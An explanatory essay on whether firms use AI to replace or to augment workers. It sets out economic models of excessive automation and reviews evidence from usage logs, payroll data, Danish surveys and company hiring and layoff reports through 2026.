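The model measures the AI's share of the work by how much uncertainty it removes. If a system narrows 500 equally likely species to 5, it counts as doing 74 percent of the work of identifying the animal, because the time needed to choose is taken to grow with the logarithm of the number of options (ln 500 is 6.2 and ln 5 is 1.6). Psychologists have found this pattern in experiments on how quickly people make simple choices. But the rule may understate the work left to a zoologist, because the last five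 species are likely to be the hardest to tell apart.

Li and colleagues also assume that the person and the AI are perfect substitutes within a visual task. The zoologist in their model finishes what the AI left undone but doesn't improve the AI's part. The firm keeps people because their work is the cheapest way to finish the task, not because of synergy. A better or cheaper model can remove that reason even if people's abilities stay the same.

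The division of a task between people and AI is therefore weak evidence that they complement each other. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) makes this point with a simpler model, in which the cost of each option includes the risk of errors, legal trouble and reputational damage. If costs rise in proportion to the amount of work, the firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper. It splits a single task only if the two cost exactly the same or if something, such as a rule requiring people to do a minimum share, prevents it from using AI alone.

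### Whether synergy shrinks as models improve

The arithmetic suggests that people's contribution to a given decision should fall as AI makes fewer mistakes, but the evidence over time is less clear. The shortfall of people working with AI, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, grew from 0.23 in the 2024 analysis to 0.35 in the 2026 analysis. However, the uncertainty range for the later figure includes the earlier one, and the two analyses cover different tasks and kinds of AI. They provide no evidence that generative AI has made synergy easier to achieve.

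People can lose their lead over AI quickly, as they did in forecasting. Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI bots on the same questions. In spring 2025 the professionals were ahead by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026).

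Combining people and bots can help most when the two perform equally well, as in the first row of the doctor's table, provided that they make different mistakes. Metaculus compared the two teams with each other, so its result doesn't show how a mixed team would have done. If the bots keep improving at a similar rate, professionals may be able to raise the bots' score by much for only a short time.

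In a study of office work that Krass describes, MIT researchers had people with relevant job experience rate the output of 40 language models on thousands of text-based tasks. The share of work that was acceptable without edits ranged from 47 to 73 percent across groups of occupations. The researchers project that success rates will reach 80 to 95 percent on most such tasks by 2029. At the lower rates, a competent person who checks the work can prevent many failures. At 95 percent, the checker has to find the one bad document in twenty without making any of the others worse.

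Checking also costs money, so firms may stop paying for it as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case, which costs $5. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer has the doctor's accuracy and perfect judgment, the review prevents 8.5 mistakes in every 100 cases, at about $59 each. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, the same review prevents 1.7 mistakes, at about $294 each. A hospital would pay that to avoid missing a fracture, but an online shop would not pay it to correct a mislabeled photo of a shoe.

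## Why a firm might automate when society loses by it

When an online shop stops paying someone to check its photo labels, society usually gains too, because the reviewer can do something more useful. This reasoning assumes that the reviewer's pay reflects what they could produce elsewhere, and that the shop bears the full cost of its decision. Economists who think firms automate too much argue that these assumptions often fail.

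### Pay above the next best job

Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $30 in the next best job, while a machine can do the same work for $35 an hour. If the firm buys the machine, it saves $5 an hour and the worker loses $10. Society is $5 an hour worse off because it spends $35 on the machine to free an hour of labor that produces only $30 elsewhere.

The $10 difference is a worker rent. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) trace rents to unions and individual bargaining, licensing rules, social norms, and employers who pay well so staff will work hard without constant supervision. They don't count extra pay for scarce skills or dangerous work as rent, because that pay reflects real costs.

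Rents also affect which jobs firms automate. Suppose the $35 machine can do two jobs equally well, and the workers in both could earn $30 elsewhere. If one job pays $40 and the other $32, the firm automates only the first. Automation therefore tends to remove the jobs with the largest rents, even if high-rent and low-rent jobs are equally easy to automate.

Automating overpaid jobs can make an economy less efficient. A firm that has to pay $40 an hour stops hiring once an extra worker would add less than $40 of output. If workers produce only $30 an hour elsewhere, the firm already employs too few of them, and automation moves more workers into the $30 work.

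### Evidence from American wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and immigration status. They then used the spread of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery across 49 industries to estimate the share of each group's tasks that automation had taken over.

If automation destroys rents, it should hurt the better-paid members of an exposed group most, because the lowest-paid members have no rent to lose. The data mostly fit this prediction. Where automation took over an extra 10 percentage points of a group's tasks, pay fell relative to less exposed groups by about 16 percent among the group's lower earners and by 25 to 30 percent between its 70th and 90th percentiles. Pay at the very top fell only about as much as at the bottom, perhaps because machines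 could not yet do some of the jobs with the highest rents.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives. They also found that groups exposed to automation had moved out of jobs that pay unusually well for a given kind of worker, or jobs that people rarely quit.

The productivity estimate is based on the assumption that automation cut the cost of a task by about 30 percent. The table shows a simplified version of the calculation for a worker who could earn $100 a day elsewhere.

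| Daily pay in the automated job | Cost of the machine | Firm saves | Worker loses | Society gains | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $84 | $36 | $20 | $16 | 56% |
| $135 | $94.50 | $40.50 | $35 | $5.50 | 86% |
| $150 | $105 | $45 | $50 | −$5 | 111% |

Their full model gives similar results. The cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3 percent over the 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 percent of that assuming a rent of 20 percent, and 90 percent assuming a rent of 35 percent. This left a net gain of 0.3 to 1.3 percent. If the rent was 50 percent, automation reduced productivity by about 0.5 percent. In their main estimate, automation raised the average real wage by 0.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent if it had destroyed no rents. In Dizikes (2026), *Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, Acemoglu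 says that managers can reduce costs while reducing productivity.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost saving. If the machine in the middle row cost half as much as the worker, the firm would save $67.50, and the lost rent would offset 52 percent of the saving. Rent dissipation is therefore most harmful when automation is "so-so". If AI did the work almost for free, workers would still lose their rents, but society would gain a lot overall. The estimates also cover a period before generative AI.

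Some of the measured rent may be compensation for unpleasant work. If a job pays $40 because it is dangerous, a machine that takes it over also removes the worker from danger. When Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for this using a 1977 survey of working conditions, one of their estimates of the rent fell from 37 to 28 percent. But they averaged the survey answers by industry, so the adjustment can't distinguish a dangerous job from a safe one in the same industry.

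Another objection is that the worker and the firm could negotiate. The worker in the first example would rather take $34 an hour than lose the job, and the firm would rather pay $34 than buy a $35 machine. If pay always adjusted like this, firms would automate only when a machine cost less than $30. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that their argument requires only that pay does not adjust fully. An employer can't change a licensing rule, for example, and an employer that pays well to encourage effort may get less of it if it cuts pay. The shift of exposed workers out of high-paying jobs suggests that pay cuts did not save those jobs.

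### When laid-off workers are also customers

Firms may automate too much even if no worker earns a rent. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) start from the fact that workers spend their wages on what firms sell. Suppose ten equal-sized firms share a market. Each can save $10 by automating a task, but the laid-off worker then spends $20 less on the industry's products. The firm that automates bears only $2 of that loss, so it gains $8. The other nine lose $18 in total, so the industry loses $10.

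If all ten firms automate one task, each saves $10 but loses $20 in sales. They can all foresee this, but each is still $8 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The lost spending per task equals the wage, times the share of income that workers spend in the industry, times the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits do not replace. In the example, the wage for the task is $40 and AI does it for $30. Workers spend half their income in the industry, and nothing replaces the income they lose.

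A firm automates a task if the saving is greater than the lost spending divided by the number of firms. The industry gains only if the saving is greater than all the lost spending. A monopoly would bear the whole loss, so it would not automate the task. With two firms, each would bear $10 of the loss and gain nothing by automating. More competition therefore makes the problem worse. In the full model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms eventually stop, but only after automating too many tasks. In one illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30 percent of lost pay. Firms in a highly competitive industry then automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits.

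Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by how they change the decision to automate.

| Policy | Effect on excess automation in the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (the same payment to everyone) | None | It adds to sales equally whether or not a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | None | It takes the same share of profit either way |
| Retraining and wage insurance | Reduces it | Displaced workers keep more of their income |
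| Giving workers a share of profits | Reduces it | Workers spend part of the firm's savings in the industry |
| Agreement among firms | At most a partial reduction | Each firm gains by breaking the agreement |
| Tax on each automated task | Ends it | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |

In the example, the right tax is $18 per task, which is what the nine rivals together lose. A firm that automated a task would then lose $10, the same as the industry as a whole. The comparison covers only this problem, so a basic income could still be worthwhile for other reasons, and a tax on automation could have drawbacks that the model leaves out, such as pushing work abroad.

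### Does the lost spending come back?

The industry's $10 loss is not necessarily a loss to society. In the basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before, so when spending falls, the price falls and the remaining customers get the same goods for less. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an essay criticizing predictions of an AI-driven collapse, argues similarly that if revenue falls at the software company ServiceNow, its customers' costs fall too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure harm by adding up profits and wages in money terms, which leaves out most of what customers gain from lower prices. They acknowledge that their measure understates the benefits when AI raises output.

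As with rents, whether society loses depends on what the displaced worker does next. If AI really costs $30 to run and the worker finds a job producing $35, society is $5 better off. If the worker can't find a job, society has spent $30 on something the worker would have done anyway.

New jobs also reduce the loss to the industry. If the worker moves to a job paying $30, they recover three-quarters of their old income, and the lost spending falls from $20 to $5. The industry then gains $5 from automating the task. If the new job pays more than the old one, firms automate too little, because each ignores the extra spending its rivals would receive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think higher pay is unlikely, because displaced workers have often suffered large and lasting pay losses, but the survey that ITIF cites is more encouraging about those who return to full-time work.

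Falling wages help less. If the wage in the example drops to $31, firms stop automating because it would save $1 but a firm's share of the lost spending would be $1.55. By then, though, workers earn only $1 more than the AI costs.

The owners' spending could also replace what the workers no longer spend. MacDonell, quoted on the financial site Finviz, argues that income from AI goes to someone who will probably spend or invest it, and that the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates if demand weakened. In the example, the owners save only $10, so they couldn't replace $20 of lost spending even if they spent all their savings in the industry. If AI did the task for $5, they would save $35 and could replace the lost $20 by spending 57 percent of their savings there.

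This reply to MacDonell leaves out the $30 that the firm pays the AI supplier, which is also somebody's income. That may not matter for a single industry, since the supplier's staff and shareholders will mostly spend the money elsewhere. But few people spend half their income on their own industry's products. If an insurance clerk who spends 3 percent of their pay on insurance loses a $40 task, the industry loses only $1.20 in sales, much less than the $10 the firm saves. Most of the lost spending falls on other industries, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a one-industry model understates the problem. But a calculation that includes the whole economy's losses should also include the AI suppliers' income and the central bank's response.

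Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which prices adjust and people save in case their skills lose value. In the model, automation raises consumption if it greatly improves productivity and many households own a share of the gains. It lowers consumption if ownership is concentrated, less-skilled workers find it harder to move up, and existing equipment becomes obsolete quickly. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes, but chose several of the key numbers for illustration, so this placement is weak evidence about which outcome will happen.

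Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the effect they describe may be too small to detect if displaced workers find jobs fast enough. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs. That would be a useful test, though an ordinary recession can produce the same pattern.

### Towns where every firm keeps its team, or none does

Another version of the argument does not assume that every firm wants to automate. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) considers local businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep their specialists. Keeping them lets a firm charge more and spend a smaller share of each sale on AI, but it must pay their salaries even when business is slow. Without them, it pays for AI only as orders arrive.

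Suppose a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI and spends $400,000 a year on salaries, while an automated firm keeps 60 cents and spends $100,000. Local workers spend two-thirds of their pay at such firms. If every firm automates, cutting its payroll by $300,000, each firm's sales fall by $200,000, from $1.1 million to $900,000.

| Yearly profit | If other firms keep their teams | If other firms automate |
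|---|---|---|
| Firm that keeps its team | $590,000 | $410,000 |
| Firm that automates | $560,000 | $440,000 |

Each firm does best to copy the others, so no firm gains by being the only one to automate or the only one to rebuild its team. An industry can therefore settle on automation because each firm expects its rivals to automate, even though every firm would earn $150,000 more if they all kept their teams and had them work with AI.

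How long a government would need to intervene depends on whether this or *The AI Layoff Trap* is the better description. If automating is always the best choice for each firm, a tax or subsidy has to stay in place for as long as the problem lasts. If firms copy one another, a temporary payment from automated firms to those that keep their teams can move the industry to the better outcome, which then lasts without further intervention.

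Banerjee and Wang find that lower wages make the trap less likely but don't remove it if enough workers would leave rather than accept them. Local ownership doesn't remove it either, because fees to a distant AI supplier still leave the region. For a national government, those fees count as a loss only if the supplier is abroad, so the argument may be stronger for countries that import most of their AI than for the United States. The model also depends on a team adding enough quality to justify a higher price. If AI alone becomes as good as the team, nobody gains from bringing the team back.

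### Automation as a bargaining tool

Managers may also automate to increase the owners' share of the profits, even if this reduces the total. Suppose a hit product earns a company $10 million a year before it pays the few engineers who know how to make it. Because nobody else can do the work, the engineers can demand $3 million. An automated process makes a slightly worse product that earns $9 million, but other people can run it, so staff get only $1 million. The owners' share rises from $7 million to $8 million while the total falls by $1 million.

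Acemoglu and colleagues use a similar case to explain why managers might avoid tools that make staff more capable, and so harder to replace. They think the motive is strongest where relations with a union are hostile, because automation reduces the firm's dependence on union members and may eventually help it get rid of the union. AI that monitors staff can have a similar effect without replacing anyone, because a manager who can enforce effort has less need to encourage it by sharing profits.

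The engineers could offer to work for $1.5 million to keep their jobs, which would leave both sides better off than automation would. But the company would still depend on them, so they could demand $3 million again the following year. A long contract might solve this if both sides trust it.

Evidence of this motive is limited. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation took well-paid jobs is consistent with it, but managers who compared costs and had no interest in bargaining power would also have automated those jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite more specific work by Li, Huang and Shi (2025), who found that firms under scrutiny over labor issues invested in AI automation rather than in other information technology. But those firms may have wanted to reduce disputes, not to gain a larger share of the profits.

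### What AI developers sell

An AI developer can charge at most what its product is worth to the buyer. If a clerk costs $60,000 a year, software that makes the clerk 15 percent more productive is worth about $9,000 a year, while software that replaces the clerk is worth up to $60,000. The total market for software that replaces workers also looks much larger, since American businesses spend far more on pay than on computers and software.

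That strong incentive is not a market failure by itself. If the clerk can produce $60,000 worth of output in another job, society gains as much from replacement as the buyer does. But the incentive can lead firms to automate at a loss to society when the clerk's pay exceeds what they would produce elsewhere, or when taxes favor the software, as some economists argue they do in the United States. The $9,000 limit applies only to an assistant that speeds up existing work. A tool that helps an engineer design something nobody could build before may be worth many times the engineer's salary.

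Past investment can also keep developers focused on automation. A company that has spent years building automation software has the data, engineers and sales staff to make and sell more of it cheaply. Acemoglu and colleagues add that a leading developer may see tools for workers as a threat to its main source of profit.

A new competitor might still hesitate to go first. Suppose the first good assistant for mechanics would cost $8 million to develop and earn $7 million, but any company could then use the lessons from it to build the next one for $3 million. Every later assistant would be profitable, but each company would rather wait for another to pay for the first. Economists widely accept this problem as a reason for public research funding. The same reasoning applies to new kinds of automation, so it supports extra funding for assistants only if they are less developed than automation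 or if rivals learn more from them.

### How developers measure progress

AI developers can improve what they measure, which is mostly how well a system works alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers research towards replacing people, because researchers treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats people. A system gains little on such tests by asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping the user learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and co-authors, who found that training a system for the highest accuracy on its own can make the people using it perform worse, because they can't tell when it will fail.

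AI's effect on the quality of people's work also depends on how they use it. In an experiment by Chen and Chan, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when AI commented on their drafts. When AI wrote the drafts, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to its version. Testing the AI alone could not have revealed either effect.

The main reason for these habits is cost. A developer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but testing people requires ethics approval, recruitment and payment. A company that paid to develop a good test of human-AI teams would also help its rivals, so companies may spend too little on such tests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing the cost through common testing platforms and simulating users with AI models during early development. They warn that simulated users probably show less bias, fatigue and emotion than real ones, and would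 reserve trials with real people for systems close to release. They would also keep testing AI on its own, which is essential for products such as self-driving cars.

The argument covers how tests could influence research but not how much investment would move if the tests changed. Companies that sell assistants already have commercial reasons to study how customers use them. A high team score would not guarantee that a tool is good for workers, since expertise-leveling tools would score well too.

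### Reasons firms have to keep people

Firms also have profit motives for choosing augmentation, such as better quality. Yang and co-authors, cited by Banerjee and Wang, found that clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist was involved than when AI provided it alone. In the example of the local firms, a team covers its $300,000 in extra salaries once sales pass $1 million. A busy firm therefore has more reason to keep its specialists than a struggling one, which may cut them to survive.

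Another reason is growth. A firm can't save more than its current costs by automating, but it can earn far more by selling something new. Acemoglu and colleagues note that people remember the Ford Motor Company for its new products, not for cutting costs by a few percentage points. This reason is weaker for a business in a saturated market.

Firms also need their employees' cooperation to build good AI systems, which often learn from the best staff. As Acemoglu and colleagues put it, few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. Even when no jobs are at risk, staff may object to giving away what makes them stand out. Banerjee and Wang cite research by Yuan and co-authors in which AI that spread top performers' knowledge could demotivate them and reduce the whole firm's productivity. A firm that wants experts' help therefore has reason to promise that it won't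 use the results to cut jobs, but experts will help only if they believe the promise.

Automation can also fail, and reversing it is expensive because the firm has to recruit and train a new team and re-establish how its members work together. Suppose successfully replacing a department would be worth $1 million, but rebuilding it after a failure would cost $1.5 million. The firm should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. Giving the department an AI assistant first would let the firm find out how reliable the AI is while it still has the staff. Managers who underestimate the cost of rebuilding, or don't notice that staff are losing skills they no longer practice, may still automate too early. When that happens, the firm loses money, but so do the people it laid off, some of whom may never earn as much again.

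## What firms and AI developers have chosen so far

Firms have profit motives both to replace staff with AI and to keep them. Usage logs, payroll records and interviews with managers give some idea of which motives have been stronger since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The clearest sign of replacement is that American employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Large layoffs that AI clearly caused are much harder to find.

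### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, is among the most detailed public records of what people use AI for. It draws on conversations with Claude, the company's AI system, which also sorts the anonymized transcripts by task and type of interaction. Two interaction types count as automation and three as augmentation.

| Type of interaction | Example | Counts as |
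|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Translate this document" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Asking for an edited email, then for a more casual version | Automation |
| Task iteration | Working on a report together over several drafts | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asking for a check of a finished contract | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asking how a tax rule works | Augmentation |

These labels describe how much the user takes part, not whether AI raises or lowers demand for labor. Automated use can raise demand, as with the accountant's receipts, and augmented use can lower it. If a manager works through ten drafts of a market report with Claude, that counts as augmented use, even if a junior analyst used to write the report.

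Handa, Tamkin and co-authors examined over 4 million early conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, and classed 43 percent as automation and 57 percent as augmentation, according to a summary accompanying *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026). In the September 2025 release, Anthropic put automation at about 50 percent on Claude.ai and 77 percent among businesses using its programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. The difference is unsurprising, since a program that sends Claude thousands of billing queries has no person available to discuss each one.

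In its March 2026 release, Anthropic (2026) reported that between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai and automation fell sharply in the API data. But that fall may not mean that businesses gave work back to people. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had grown to a large share of API traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests that the index counts as separate tasks. A change in the mix of requests can move the average even if no customer changes how it works. Over the same three months, the shares of API traffic from automated sales outreach and from automated trading at least doubled.

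The June 2026 release has better evidence on how the product affects delegation, though it contains no new overall split. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products and a single instruction in Claude Code. The rating gap was still 0.26 points when the products ran on the same class of model. A developer can therefore probably shift use towards automation by changing the product around a model, though people who already want to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code.

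Users stayed more involved in well-paid kinds of work. In Anthropic's chat and office products, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 53% more turns than those from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 34% more in each turn. Anthropic interprets this as closer to augmenting labor than displacing it.

Anthropic also matched about 9,700 people's Claude usage to their survey answers. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and 57 percent of all respondents felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30 percent worked in computing, a field that employs 4 percent of American workers, so the survey is weak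 evidence about people whom AI has already replaced.

The index covers one company's products and counts conversations, not hours of work or jobs. It can show that businesses use AI to automate a good deal. Economists have turned to payroll data to find out what happened to the workers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

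Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations.

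The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs left at a falling rate, whereas layoffs would have raised it. Base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar pattern using a different method. TechInformed reports that they found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25.

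Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Economic Index to test whether the type of AI use matters for employment. In occupations where the share of automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less, after controlling for augmented and overall use. With later releases of the index, the gap was about 8 points. It was smaller for older workers. Augmented use had no clear link with young people's employment, but was associated with growth of about 2 points for workers aged 41 to 49 and slightly under 2 points for those over 50.

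This is the best available evidence that using AI to automate tasks replaces workers, while using it collaboratively does not. It compares occupations, however, and those with easily specified tasks may both attract one-line instructions to Claude and be vulnerable to other pressures. The researchers suggest that AI substitutes for what people learn from books and complements what they learn from experience, which would explain why young workers fare worse.

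### Other explanations for the gap

Critics have proposed several causes other than AI. Interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may make firms reluctant to hire people who need close supervision. The pandemic disrupted young people's education, and exposed jobs tend to require degrees. The table shows how adjusting for each of these changes the estimated gap in the ADP data. This time, the comparison is only between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth.

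| Adjustment | Growth in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Interest rates look like a poor explanation, as the same researchers argued in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces knowledge that colleges teach, but the smaller, adjusted figure is right if graduates have been struggling for other reasons. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so the range of 9 to 18 points is a fairer summary than either figure alone.

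Exposed occupations had also been on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, during the pandemic, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level. The decline continued for more than three years after the gain was gone.

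A larger worry is that ADP's clients may not be typical, because the sample leans towards larger firms and exposed occupations. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government household survey, where the range of uncertainty includes zero. Some government payroll data show a pattern like ADP's, so the direction is fairly credible, but the national gap could be much smaller than the headline figure.

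### Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not

If AI is causing the decline in young people's jobs, the decline should be concentrated in firms that use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) checks this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. After chatbots arrived, earnings and hours changed by nearly the same amount for workers who used them and workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent by the end of 2024.

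Employment also fell among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no larger decline than other workplaces, and the kinds of people they hired did not change. This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI adoption directly caused the American decline.

The comparison between firms has three weaknesses. About 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers did nothing to promote AI, so it compares heavier users with lighter ones. It also misses anything that affects all firms, such as employers postponing hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. And the data end in December 2024, before coding agents such as Claude Code were available, whereas the American gap has kept growing.

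The Danish study also found some of the new work that supporters of pro-worker AI hope for. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, rising to about 17 percent where employers promoted its use. These tasks included checking AI's output, drafting rules for its use and fitting it into existing systems. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupations than for other workers, but few users had done so, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

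Results for other European countries are similar. Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, matched survey answers with the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because successful firms may be quicker to adopt AI, which would make it look more useful than it is, they predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. AI adoption raised labor productivity by 4 percent, and they found no short-run reduction in employment. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise found faster productivity growth in European and American industries that use more AI, but no clear link with employment. These averages could easily hide a change in who gets hired, since workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the ADP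 sample.

Job advertisements agree better with the American payroll data. In *Displacement or Complementarity?*, Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia found that after ChatGPT's release, American employers advertised fewer jobs in occupations prone to automation and more in those prone to augmentation. However, advertisements are a weaker measure than payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton in which generative AI led employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

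### Hiring plans and layoffs

Managers' accounts fit the view that firms are cutting future jobs more than present ones. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the reductions in hiring were at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

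One company cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's rules. Another decided it did not need junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with Claude's help. Those executives' conversations might well count as augmentation in the Economic Index, which is one reason to be wary of using its labels to measure effects on jobs.

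Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. All of them are Anthropic's customers, and managers could only guess how many people their firms would have hired without AI. Faisal adds that the cuts first affected contractors, especially those abroad. American payroll data would miss many of these contractors.

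Some companies have attributed large layoffs to AI. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut nearly half its workforce in early 2026 and named AI as the reason, according to SmarterX. In February, the Australian logistics-software company WiseTech Global said it would cut roughly 2,000 jobs over two years as part of a "deep AI transformation", Switzer reported.

A company has reasons to blame AI for layoffs whether or not it is the cause. Investors may prefer a story about efficiency to an admission that managers hired too many people or that sales are weak. New York State filings provide a partial check, because employers planning mass layoffs there must file a notice with a box to tick if technology is a cause. According to kcalhoon, a personal blog, none of the 160 companies that had filed since March 2025, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, ticked that box. The blog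 takes this as proof that claims of AI layoffs are wrong, but a company may prefer not to tell a regulator what it tells investors, and a firm that stops recruiting files no notice.

Announcements of AI layoffs are therefore weak evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced. They probably exaggerate how many existing jobs AI has taken and leave out the jobs that firms never advertise because of AI. A better test for Block would be whether it can sustain its business with half the staff or ends up rehiring.

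In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut 45 call-center jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said that calls were increasing, and the next month the bank reversed the decision and conceded that the jobs were not redundant. The bank could correct the mistake easily because the staff had not yet left.

### What AI companies do with their own staff

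AI developers use the newest tools on their own work, so their staffing may be an early sign of what other firms will do. Anthropic has expanded while using AI and now has more than 3,500 employees, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), its economists report that output per employee rose as people adopted new tools, in sales and contract work as well as programming. By August 2026, AI agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked.

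The company has favored experienced people as it has grown. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. The number of juniors could still have risen. If the technical staff doubled from 100 to 200, for example, the number of juniors would have grown from 21 to 28. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that openings for junior technical roles have plummeted since December 2025.

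AI has created work for the remaining employees as well as removing it. Agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees use to manage agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. One team that used to write short texts for the company's website now writes prompts and tests for Claude. People with at least a year at the company moved between departments 50 percent more often in 2026 than in 2025.

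Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes how researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report and its framing, partly because the company was expected to list on the stock market. A company that sells AI gains from evidence that AI makes staff more productive. Anthropic's sales have also been growing unusually fast, which gives it a reason to hire. A bank or insurer with a stable number of customers lacks that reason, and the same tools could lead it to employ fewer people.

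Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that although AI wrote most of its production code, about 88 percent of code changes still required a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The figure gives every change equal weight, so one that needed a sentence of instruction counts as much as one that took an engineer all day. It shows that people remained involved in most changes, but not how many engineers the company needed or how long they would stay involved. Both companies' figures suggest that human attention limits what agents can do. In that situation, Restrepo's model predicts high pay for the remaining human work until machines can do it too.

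### Is the fall in junior hiring inefficient?

The evidence shows a tilt towards automation in business use of Claude through the API and in the hiring of young Americans for exposed jobs, but not across the whole labor market. The Danish results also leave room for doubt about how much of the hiring decline AI caused. Nobody knows how much automation would be best for society, so a 77 percent share of automated use could be too high or too low.

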